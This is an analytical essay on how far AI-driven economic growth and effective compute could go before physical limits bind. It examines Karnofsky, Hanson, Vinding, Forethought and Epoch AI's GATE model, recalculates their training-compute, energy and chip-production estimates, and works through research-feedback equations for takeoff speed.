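The better-known version of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, assumed growth of only 2% a year, which doubles the economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years,

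$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3\times10^{70}$$

To count the atoms, Karnofsky takes the highest estimate he found for the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion Suns, and treats all of it as hydrogen. This gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, so each one would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

The count is probably too high because most of that mass is dark matter. But at 2% annual growth, a count ten times too high would move the date by only 116 years, the time the economy takes to grow tenfold. The table shows how long growth could last before each atom had to support an economy as large as today's world economy.

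| Growth | Earth (10^50 atoms) | Solar system (10^57) | Galaxy (10^70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 5,800 years | 6,600 years | 8,100 years |
| Doubling every 15 years | 2,500 years | 2,800 years | 3,500 years |
| Doubling every year | 166 years | 189 years | 233 years |
| Doubling every month | 14 years | 16 years | 19 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 6 years | 7 years | 9 years |

Karnofsky puts the limit at about 250 years of yearly doubling or 20 years of monthly doubling. Both figures assume access to the whole galaxy, but even at the speed of light, nobody could reach more than about 130 stars in 20 years. Counting only the atoms within reach lowers the limits to about 207 and 16 years.

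He concludes that the present growth rate is temporary. Growth could gradually stagnate, speed up until it reaches a limit, or end in a catastrophe. He thinks stagnation is not the most likely of these, because the long-run trend is towards faster growth. The arithmetic doesn't favour any of the three. It also allows thousands of years of ordinary growth, so it can't show that a change is due this century.

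### Value without more matter

Hanson wrote his post in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". Caplan argued that if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop anyone from getting richer. He added that computing power need not be a problem either, because the virtual world would not have to be accurate at the microscopic level. Readers answered that simulations also run on matter and energy, and that people would eventually have to choose between running more minds and giving each mind a better world.

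Hanson's own answer relied on human preferences. Suppose someone at subsistence level values income by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. They can either multiply their income by 20 for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and multiply it by 10^140 if every die shows a one. The certain rise is worth √20, or about 4.5. The gamble is worth 10^70 × 10^−69, or 10, so this person should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience is good enough to make anyone want that gamble.

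Caplan replied in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) by imagining a universe with one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, where whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether someone with a normal income would really give up half of it for an arbitrarily small chance of living like that. One of Caplan's readers added that if people satisfy their most important wishes first, even endless wishes might have a limited total value.

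Karnofsky tried to give the objection as much room as possible in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He supposed that the best second of a person's life was worth as much as a year of the whole world's output, and that every atom in the galaxy became a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would overtake even this after about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, partly because he counts 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year instead of 3 × 10^7.)

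He also argues that even if that much value is possible, steady growth is an unlikely way to reach it. A civilisation that understood how to arrange matter for the most value would probably do so quickly and then be near the limit. This argument holds whether the limit is high or low, which makes it more useful than the atom count.

In the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, one commenter compared the atom count to dividing Jeff Bezos's fortune by his 78 organs. That gives about three billion dollars per organ, but it doesn't measure what a liver can produce. Karnofsky agreed that the atom count is an intuition pump and not an airtight argument. Another commenter proposed replacing atoms with the Bekenstein bound, under which the galaxy could hold about 4 × 10^106 bits. Even an economy that started with a single bit and grew 2% a year would reach that limit in about 12,400 years. But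 bits measure storage, and nobody knows how much value a bit can carry.

Vinding considers a version of the objection in which value may depend on how people arrange matter, not on how much of it they have. A Go board, for example, has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. He replies that people pay for the actual state of a song or a film, not for the number of states it could have been in. He adds that every economy has to move goods or information, which takes energy.

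These replies show that a large number of possible arrangements is not valuable in itself, but they leave open how valuable the best arrangement could be. As Ord noted in a comment on Hanson's post, if there are finitely many possible states and each has a finite value, some maximum must exist, but this doesn't tell us how large it is. Physics limits how many minds a galaxy can run, while the value each mind gets from its life depends on what it wants. Hanson's dice are good evidence about humans, though he accepts that someone could perhaps design creatures with far more extreme preferences. The case against endless growth is therefore strong for humans but weaker for minds in general.

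### Energy limits and declining growth

Vinding's main argument concerns energy and computation, which are easier to measure than value. He uses calculations by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. To meet that demand, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land in less than 350 years and the oceans as well in 400. Energy use would equal the Sun's whole output after about 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy after 2,500. Fusion would not help for long, because after 1,400 years any energy source would have to produce more power than the Sun.

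For computation, Vinding relies on Lloyd's limit and on Krauss and Starkman's 600-year limit. He also calculates that if the economy doubled every 15 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's living standard after 3,000 years. If Hanson's next mode doubled the economy every 15 days, growth would reach that point in about eight years. Vinding says less than 30 because he conservatively assumes a hundredfold speed-up. He concludes that growth must fall to nearly zero very soon compared with the trillion years that civilisation might last.

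This conclusion is hard to avoid for energy and computation, but it allows for centuries of fast growth first. Vinding's separate evidence about the near future is that world product has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. Earlier in history, three doublings usually brought faster growth. He infers that growth rates may already have peaked, though he does not claim this is most likely. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he adds that economists' long-range forecasts generally show growth continuing to decline, and that Hanson is an outlier.

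### Room for 10^17 workers

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider it very unlikely that physical limits would prevent explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, this century. They estimate that physics would allow computers on Earth to perform 10^40 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic, each year. If simulating one worker takes 10^23 FLOP a year, that is enough for 10^17 workers, or ten million times the present population.

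The division is correct, and 10^23 is slightly cautious, since Carlsmith's best guess comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. His higher estimate of 10^16 FLOP a second would reduce the number of workers to about 3 × 10^16. A more important assumption is that AI software will be as efficient as the brain.

Erdil and Besiroglu do not derive the 10^40, but it passes a rough check. It equals 3 × 10^32 FLOP a second. If each operation erased a thousand bits at room temperature, the Landauer limit would require about 9 × 10^14 watts, or half a percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. With today's technology, using the AI chip described earlier, the same computation would need almost 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the chips would weigh about 600 kilograms for every square metre of the Earth's surface.

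Workers also need more than computation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if each worker used as much energy as a person does now, the economy could grow by only three to four orders of magnitude. They say that humans use 0.01% of the energy reaching the Earth, but figures elsewhere in their paper imply 0.1%. The lower share matches standard estimates of about 2 × 10^13 watts used out of 1.7 × 10^17 received. The next table shows how long growth of 30% a year could continue under each limit if efficiency did not improve.

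| Limit | Room for growth | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Habitable land left to build on | 67 times | 16 |
| Sunlight, if humans use 0.1% | 1,000 times | 26 |
| Sunlight, if humans use 0.01% | 10,000 times | 35 |
| Computation for virtual workers | 10 million times | 61 |

Erdil and Besiroglu are right that these limits are too remote to stop explosive growth from starting, but they would end it within a few decades unless the economy gets more output from each joule and each square metre or expands beyond the Earth. With Hanson's two-week doubling time, growth would use up even the 10,000-fold supply of sunlight in about six months.

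## Forethought's estimate of the growth left before physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu start from the total amount of computation that physics might allow on Earth, whereas Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from present AI systems and estimates how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute they could still gain. Those gains could come from better software, which gets more out of the same chips, from better chips, which get more out of the same energy, or from more chips, which use more energy and material.

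| Source of growth | Forethought's figure (OOMs) | Recalculated | Least certain input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 10 | How far algorithms can surpass the brain |
| Better chips | 6 | 5 to 7 | Bits erased per operation |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | 5.5 | AI's future share of electricity |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | a further 9 | a further 11 | Whether anyone could build this |

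Effective compute is the product of all these factors, so their OOMs add together. Forethought gets 18 OOMs from software and chip technology together, 23 after adding chip production on Earth, and 32 with the Sun's whole output. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same estimates. Its summary gives software 13 OOMs, which would make the last two totals 24 and 33, but the main text gives 12.

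The recalculated totals are about 21 to 23 OOMs on Earth and 32 to 34 with the Sun. They are close to Forethought's totals partly by luck, because the corrections go in opposite directions and the software figure alone could easily be wrong by several OOMs.

Only chip production is outward growth in Hutter's sense, so 18 of the 23 OOMs would need hardly any extra matter. According to Davidson and colleagues, every three OOMs of effective compute have recently brought a jump in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, 23 OOMs would bring nearly eight more such jumps.

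### Training compared with a human lifetime

Forethought assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person needs roughly 10^24 FLOP to grow up and become an expert. Forethought expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same things. This suggests that better software could make training at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient, since brains show that such efficient learning is possible.

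This is the better-supported part of the software estimate, though it depends on a guess about how much computation the brain performs. If the brain performed 10^16 FLOP a second, the gap would shrink to 4 orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person started learning.

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on human learning. These come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, who list seven possible gains:

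| Improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
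| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the lower figures gives about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and the upper figures give 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the upper end to 10. This lowers the midpoint of Forethought's software estimate from 14 OOMs to 12.

The largest factor comes from a rule for training language models, which recommends about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in the model. A brain has around 10^14 connections, so by this rule it should learn from 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden count one piece per second of life, which gives only 10^9. They cite a calculation that a model with a better balance between size and data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. But one piece per second is a convention, and a higher count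 would shrink the gain considerably. They also point out that the rule may not apply to brains.

Davidson and Houlden's 12 OOMs refer to greater ability from the same training run, so the software limit corresponds to what present methods would achieve with 10^41 FLOP. The figure can't mean that developers will train the same system with a trillionth of the computation, because that would leave 10^17 FLOP, which the AI chip described earlier performs in under two minutes. Nobody has trained a system with anywhere near 10^41 FLOP, and the measured gains are much smaller than 12 OOMs. In the largest example Davidson and Houlden cite, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years.

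Forethought describes the distance to the limit as a "massive remaining uncertainty" and admits a fair amount of guesswork. It also cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an intelligence explosion based on software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

Software progress could slow down long before reaching the limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the quality of software *r* times, and progress accelerates only while *r* is above 1. Their median estimate is that *r* starts at 1.2 when AI takes over all AI research. They assume that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. It would therefore drop to 1 after a sixth of the distance, or about 2 of the 11 OOMs in their median case, and each doubling after that would take longer than the last.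 They say the assumption of a steady fall could easily be very wrong in either direction.

### GPT-6 Astra's training run

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the 10^29 FLOP figure can now be tested. Forethought's extrapolation already looked doubtful before then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that each GPT model used to be about two orders of magnitude larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but it fell short. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with its next flagship model.

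It did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware. OpenAI does not appear to have published the total number of operations, but a rough estimate is possible. Each GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that. An unofficial page, *GPT 6*, puts the main stage of training between about January and July 2026, or 1.6 × 10^7 seconds. This gives

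$$10^5 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 1.6\times10^{7} \approx 1.6\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Every input is uncertain, but not by enough to make 10^29 FLOP plausible. If all 100,000 GPUs had run at full speed for the whole period, using 8-bit numbers to double their rate, the total would be only 8 × 10^27 FLOP. At the estimated rate, they would take 32 years to reach 10^29 FLOP. Even the 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang says are planned for future models would take eight years.

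The next table shows how the starting point changes the software estimate, keeping the 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on human learning.

| Computation used for training | OOMs above human learning | Total room for software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP (Forethought) | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 10^28 FLOP (Davidson and Houlden) | 4 | 8 to 14 | 11 |
| 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP (estimate for Astra) | 3.2 | 7.2 to 13.2 | 10 |

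(Davidson and Houlden's own range is wider, at 6 to 16 OOMs, because they allow for an error of two OOMs either way in the first step.)

The ceiling depends on the brain and on the seven factors, so a smaller training run does not lower it. If an AI system matches human experts after 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, its developers have already made nearly two orders of magnitude of the progress that Forethought expected later. If Astra is still worse than an expert for the same amount of computation, the remaining gap is larger than the table suggests.

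The original figure of 5 OOMs may also be right for a later model. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the supply of chips could allow a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. If the first model to match human experts is trained in a run of that size, 5 OOMs would remain.

### Operations per joule

Forethought measures chip technology by the number of operations a chip performs per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, or a little over 2 orders of magnitude. The other 4 orders of magnitude would require a different kind of chip.

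The full figure of 6 comes from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one must erase at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It puts present chips at 10^13 FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs. An Nvidia B200 performs about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the result to 6.8.

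The figure of 10 erasures per operation is a more serious problem. A conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and each gate loses information. If the circuit erased 300 bits per multiplication, only 5 OOMs would remain. To erase only 10, it would have to carry out nearly all its intermediate steps reversibly, yet Forethought presents this as the limit for irreversible computing. Forethought acknowledges that fully reversible computing could go beyond 6 OOMs but doesn't estimate how far.

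### From data centres to the Sun

For chip production, Forethought assumes energy will run out first. It estimates that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of this, which puts AI chips at 0.1 to 0.3%. Their share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 OOMs, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

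The result looks cautious when converted into watts. World electricity generation averages about 3.5 × 10^12 watts, so AI's starting share is 3.5 to 10 billion watts. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1 to 3 × 10^15 watts, which is only 1 or 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The solar input is well measured, but the hundredfold rise in AI's share is a judgement about how much electricity other users would give up.

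The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, so Forethought multiplies its Earth-based estimate by another billion to get the further 9 OOMs. But the Earth-based estimate uses only a small part of the sunlight reaching the Earth. A billion times the power it uses is 1 to 3 × 10^24 watts, less than 1% of the Sun's output. Chips that used the Sun's entire output would add about 11 OOMs instead of 9.

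Forethought doesn't calculate how much material these chips would need. At 1,000 watts per kilogram, as in the earlier example, the Earth-based total would take one to three billion tonnes of chips, comparable to the roughly two billion tonnes of steel the world makes each year. Chips using the Sun's entire output would have a mass of 4 × 10^23 kilograms. A complete sphere of solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun, at one kilogram per square metre, would add 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms. The total is about 11% of the Earth's mass, but less than half a percent of the solar system's matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium. With chips like today's, computing in the solar system would therefore use all the Sun's output long before it used up the total supply of matter, though particular elements could run short much earlier.

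### Why factories are slower than software

Each of the three kinds of progress could feed back on itself, because better AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or direct the robots that build chip factories. These feedback loops have different generation times. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
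|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Months to refit factories, then about a year to print as many chips as already exist | 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and running the factories | Years to build a factory | 80% |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because all the work happens on computers and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and the experiments are physical. Production comes last because it also needs capable robots.

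The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. In software and chip research, new ideas get harder to find, which may prevent acceleration. But twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in robot design makes the next doubling faster. The percentages leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough.

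One scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible is a fast software explosion that slows down after about 3 orders of magnitude, followed by a much slower expansion of chip technology and factories. In that case, significantly superhuman AI would arrive only after long delays and a lot of construction.

### How long 14 OOMs of production would take

Fourteen orders of magnitude equal 46.5 doublings, which would take about 46 years at one doubling a year. The recent pace has been close to that rate, since Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. The first five orders of magnitude, which need only energy from the Earth, would take about 17 years.

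Researchers at Forethought also estimated how fast robots and factories could multiply if AI did all the thinking. American factories produce value equal to about half their physical capital each year, which suggests the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. AI management might cut this to one year. A second method starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories would lengthen this time and cheaper planning would shorten it, which again gives about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

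Forethought's researchers expect growth to speed up after that, because robots get cheaper as people build more of them. Experience in other industries suggests that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They use animals to estimate a lower bound on the doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. The table compares several possibilities.

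| Assumption | Years for 5 OOMs | Years for 14 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year | 17 | 46 |
| One doubling every five years | 83 | 233 |
| Starts at one year, growth rate doubles after every three doublings, no doubling faster than six weeks | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| The same without a minimum | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The second row matters because the one-year estimate assumes that robots and factories produce only more robots and factories. One of the researchers conceded that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and 14 orders of magnitude of growth in chip production would take more than two centuries.

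Another objection is that a factory powered by today's solar panels can't copy itself in weeks, because a panel takes between one and four years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number would take about 70% of that time to double, or between 8 months and almost three years. Defenders of faster growth reply that this limit applies only to current panels, and that duckweed runs on sunlight and doubles within days. The reply is fair as a claim about what physics allows, but somebody still has to invent a solar panel that repays the energy used to make it as quickly as duckweed does.

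Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions that step in particular. It considers very rapid progress in AI research quite plausible, but doubts that having many excellent AI workers would be enough to produce radical physical technology within a couple of years. If those workers have to wait for experiments, the pace in the third row of the table is much too fast.

Mining raises a similar difficulty, since a new mine usually takes more than a decade to go from exploration to production. Forethought's researchers answer that a three-year construction time does not limit mines to one doubling every three years, because a growing robot workforce could build eight times as many mines in each round. They add that innovation has made up for scarce raw materials in the past. But one reader pointed out that the world economy has grown by only four or five OOMs in the last 10,000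 years. Its success with raw materials over that range is reasonable evidence about the next OOM of growth, but weak evidence about the next 14.

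## Resource constraints inside models of AI takeoff

Forethought estimated how much room for growth is left and, separately, how fast factories and software could use it up. Takeoff models calculate how quickly AI would go from assisting human researchers to far surpassing them, and must include both factors at once. A shortage of chips, money or energy can weaken the feedback long before any final limit matters. Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

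### The research equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, which in AI research usually means the efficiency of the software. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ sets their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 52% faster. The positive number β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as *A* rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts its growth rate by 29% if nothing else changes.

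A fixed group of human researchers therefore makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. With these values, keeping the growth rate steady would take 78% more researchers each time *A* doubles.

The result changes if AI systems do the research. Let *C* be the compute that runs them. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* = *CA*. As Ord shows, putting this into the equation gives

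$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. In the example, each doubling of *A* adds researchers, which speeds up research by 52%, but also makes ideas harder to find, which slows it by 29%. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7% with each doubling. The example's ratio λ/β is 1.2, the same as Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for software.

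The table keeps λ at 0.6 and starts every case at a growth rate of one doubling a year.

| Researchers | β | Exponent on *A* | Growth after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of humans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 times | 20 times |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.5 | 1.1 | 70 times | 135,000 times |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.6 | 1.0 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.9 | 0.7 | 11 times | 42 times |

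The first two rows have the same diminishing returns to ideas, yet growth slows down in one and becomes infinite after 14.4 years in the other. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 prevents infinite growth, and nobody knows β precisely enough to tell these two values apart.

Ord points out that this is strictly a "labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound, because developers could also try to make the AIs more intelligent. He lists work by Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project among recent differential-equation models of this feedback.

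In the equation, compute affects the speed of research but not whether growth accelerates. Doubling the number of chips speeds up research by 52%, and a laboratory with a thousandth of the chips would still reach infinity, only later. This can't be right if AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think.

### When extra researchers stop helping

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Suppose that research effort *R* depends equally on labour *L* and experimental compute *E*:

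$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The next table shows how much research effort grows when the number of researchers rises and the compute for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
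| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | 250,000 times | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Near that ceiling, progress slows as it would with a fixed workforce. At an elasticity of 0.8, though, research can still become more than ten times faster before it slows, which would be a dramatic change even if it didn't last.

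In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for AI companies. One of their two specifications suggested that labour easily replaces compute, and the other that compute is a serious bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven other economists, calls these findings inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody is sure whether experiments need more compute as training runs get larger. If small experiments are informative enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. That gain disappears if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

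Laboratories may also have neglected algorithms that would suit a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but perhaps only because companies kept making their runs larger. AI researchers with fixed compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a plausible way around the bottleneck, but there is no evidence yet of how much it would help.

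Factors other than compute could also be bottlenecks. In a paper on research fields from cancer treatment to software design, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard equation's assumption that λ is constant, so that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times faster. People or machines would have to divide the research into an ever larger number of useful tasks and then recombine the results, which the piece considers implausible at such numbers. It still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

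### The price of chips in GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, presented an early formal model of takeoff. Davidson assumed that AI systems trained with more compute can automate harder tasks. He introduced the "FLOP gap", the difference between the training compute at which AI starts to affect the world economy significantly and the training compute at which it can do every task.

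Epoch AI built this gap into *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy that anyone can run with their own settings. The share of automated tasks rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective training compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years with a gap of 4 OOMs and eight years with a gap of 8.

An imaginary planner decides each year how to divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. Investment in AI therefore has a cost in present consumption. Chips also get more expensive the faster the planner buys them. If *g* is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock of compute, each chip costs

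$$\frac{(1 + a g)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi\,a\,g}$$

times its normal price, where *a* sets the timescale and χ is how sharply the cost rises. Epoch AI's researchers use values of χ above 2, because chip factories take about two years to build and need specialised equipment. With χ = 3 and *a* = 1 year, chips cost 2.3 times as much if the planner adds as many as already exist, and 44 times as much if the planner adds ten times that number. About 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete every year.

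In the formula, a large enough sum always buys more chips at once, so the planner is limited only by how much it is willing to pay. This is a sensible way to describe moderate growth, but it is too optimistic at very high growth rates because a real factory takes time to build at any price.

### Heat, energy and ceilings in GATE

*GATE* accounts for energy through a limit on heat. The researchers multiply the best efficiency they think conventional chips could reach, 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, by 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives in a year. This gives a limit of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, a fiftieth of the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu used for computing on Earth. The lower limit is still equivalent to about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips for every person alive. Usable compute levels off smoothly near the limit. If the planner owns enough hardware to perform 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, only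 half of it is usable, and ten times as much hardware raises usable compute only to 91% of the limit.

This is of little use for predicting the next few years, when the constraint is likely to be electricity and chip supply rather than the planet's temperature. The paper lists electricity supply, chip manufacturing capacity and infrastructure as constraints that future versions of the model should include explicitly.

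Hardware and software both have explicit ceilings, which users can change. For software efficiency *S*, the growth rate that research would otherwise produce gets multiplied by

$$\frac{\log S_{\max} - \log S}{\log S_{\max} - \log S_0}$$

where $S_0$ is the starting efficiency. Progress therefore slows from the beginning. Halfway to the ceiling in OOMs, it runs at half speed. In logistic growth, by contrast, a system 5 OOMs below its ceiling grows only 0.001% more slowly than it would without one.

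Suppose that research would otherwise double software efficiency every year. The time needed to gain 5 OOMs then depends on the ceiling as follows.

| Software ceiling | Years to gain 5 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 6 OOMs above the start | 36 |
| 10 OOMs | 23 |
| 12 OOMs | 21 |
| None | 17 |

Raising the ceiling a hundredfold, from 10 to 12 OOMs, brings the date forward by only about a year and a half, while lowering it to 6 OOMs delays the date by almost 13 years. Uncertainty about the ceiling therefore matters mainly if the ceiling might be close. Epoch AI's researchers also assumed the shape of the slowdown, which they chose for flexibility, not because measurements support it.

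A ceiling on effective compute can also stop automation partway. If effective compute peaks one OOM short of what full automation needs and the FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, AI can do about three quarters of the tasks. At the default substitutability between tasks, even unlimited AI labour on those tasks would raise the economy's total labour input only about eightfold if displaced workers did not take up the remaining tasks. Full automation would allow open-ended expansion.

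The time needed to move data between chips could limit compute first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that it could severely constrain training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. *GATE* leaves this limit out because it treats compute as a single quantity, without distinguishing steps that can run in parallel from steps that must run in sequence.

### Land and raw materials

Users of *GATE* can include a fixed factor of production that stands for land or natural resources. Its weight in the economy is zero by default and can be set as high as 0.3. At that setting, a millionfold increase in all other inputs raises output about 16,000-fold instead of a millionfold. Resources slow growth but never run out, because the production function lets other inputs replace them indefinitely. A real material limit, such as the minimum amount of iron in a steel beam, would need an elasticity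 of substitution below 1, as in the example of researchers and experiments.

The researchers also hold the economy's technology level fixed, apart from AI hardware and software. They explain that letting AI speed up other research would often produce hyperbolic growth, with unlimited future consumption that the planner's calculation can't handle. Avoiding this would probably require modeling limits on energy, heat and raw materials, which is partly why they left out one of the most explosive mechanisms.

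Erdil and Besiroglu show how easily that mechanism produces an explosion. In their simple economy, AI allows investment to increase labour just as it increases the number of machines. Let κ be the share of the exponents that belongs to these reproducible inputs, and *r* the return to research. Growth is hyperbolic if *r* + κ exceeds 1. A well-known estimate for the American economy puts *r* at only 0.32, so κ has to exceed 0.68. If natural resources had the weight of 0.3 that *GATE* allows, κ would be 0.7 and the sum 1.02, barely above the threshold. A slightly larger weight for resources would stop the acceleration, even if none of them ran out.

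### Several weak loops together

Research in one sector often helps another. Better software can design better chips, and better chips speed up software research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of such sectors and look for the condition under which growth accelerates.

Suppose that raising the level of software by 1% speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.4%, and that raising the level of chips by 1% speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But if both levels rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. If the effect on the other sector were 0.2% instead of 0.4%, growth would gradually slow. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*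 uses similar reasoning to argue that overall progress is more likely to accelerate than progress in software, chip technology or chip production alone.

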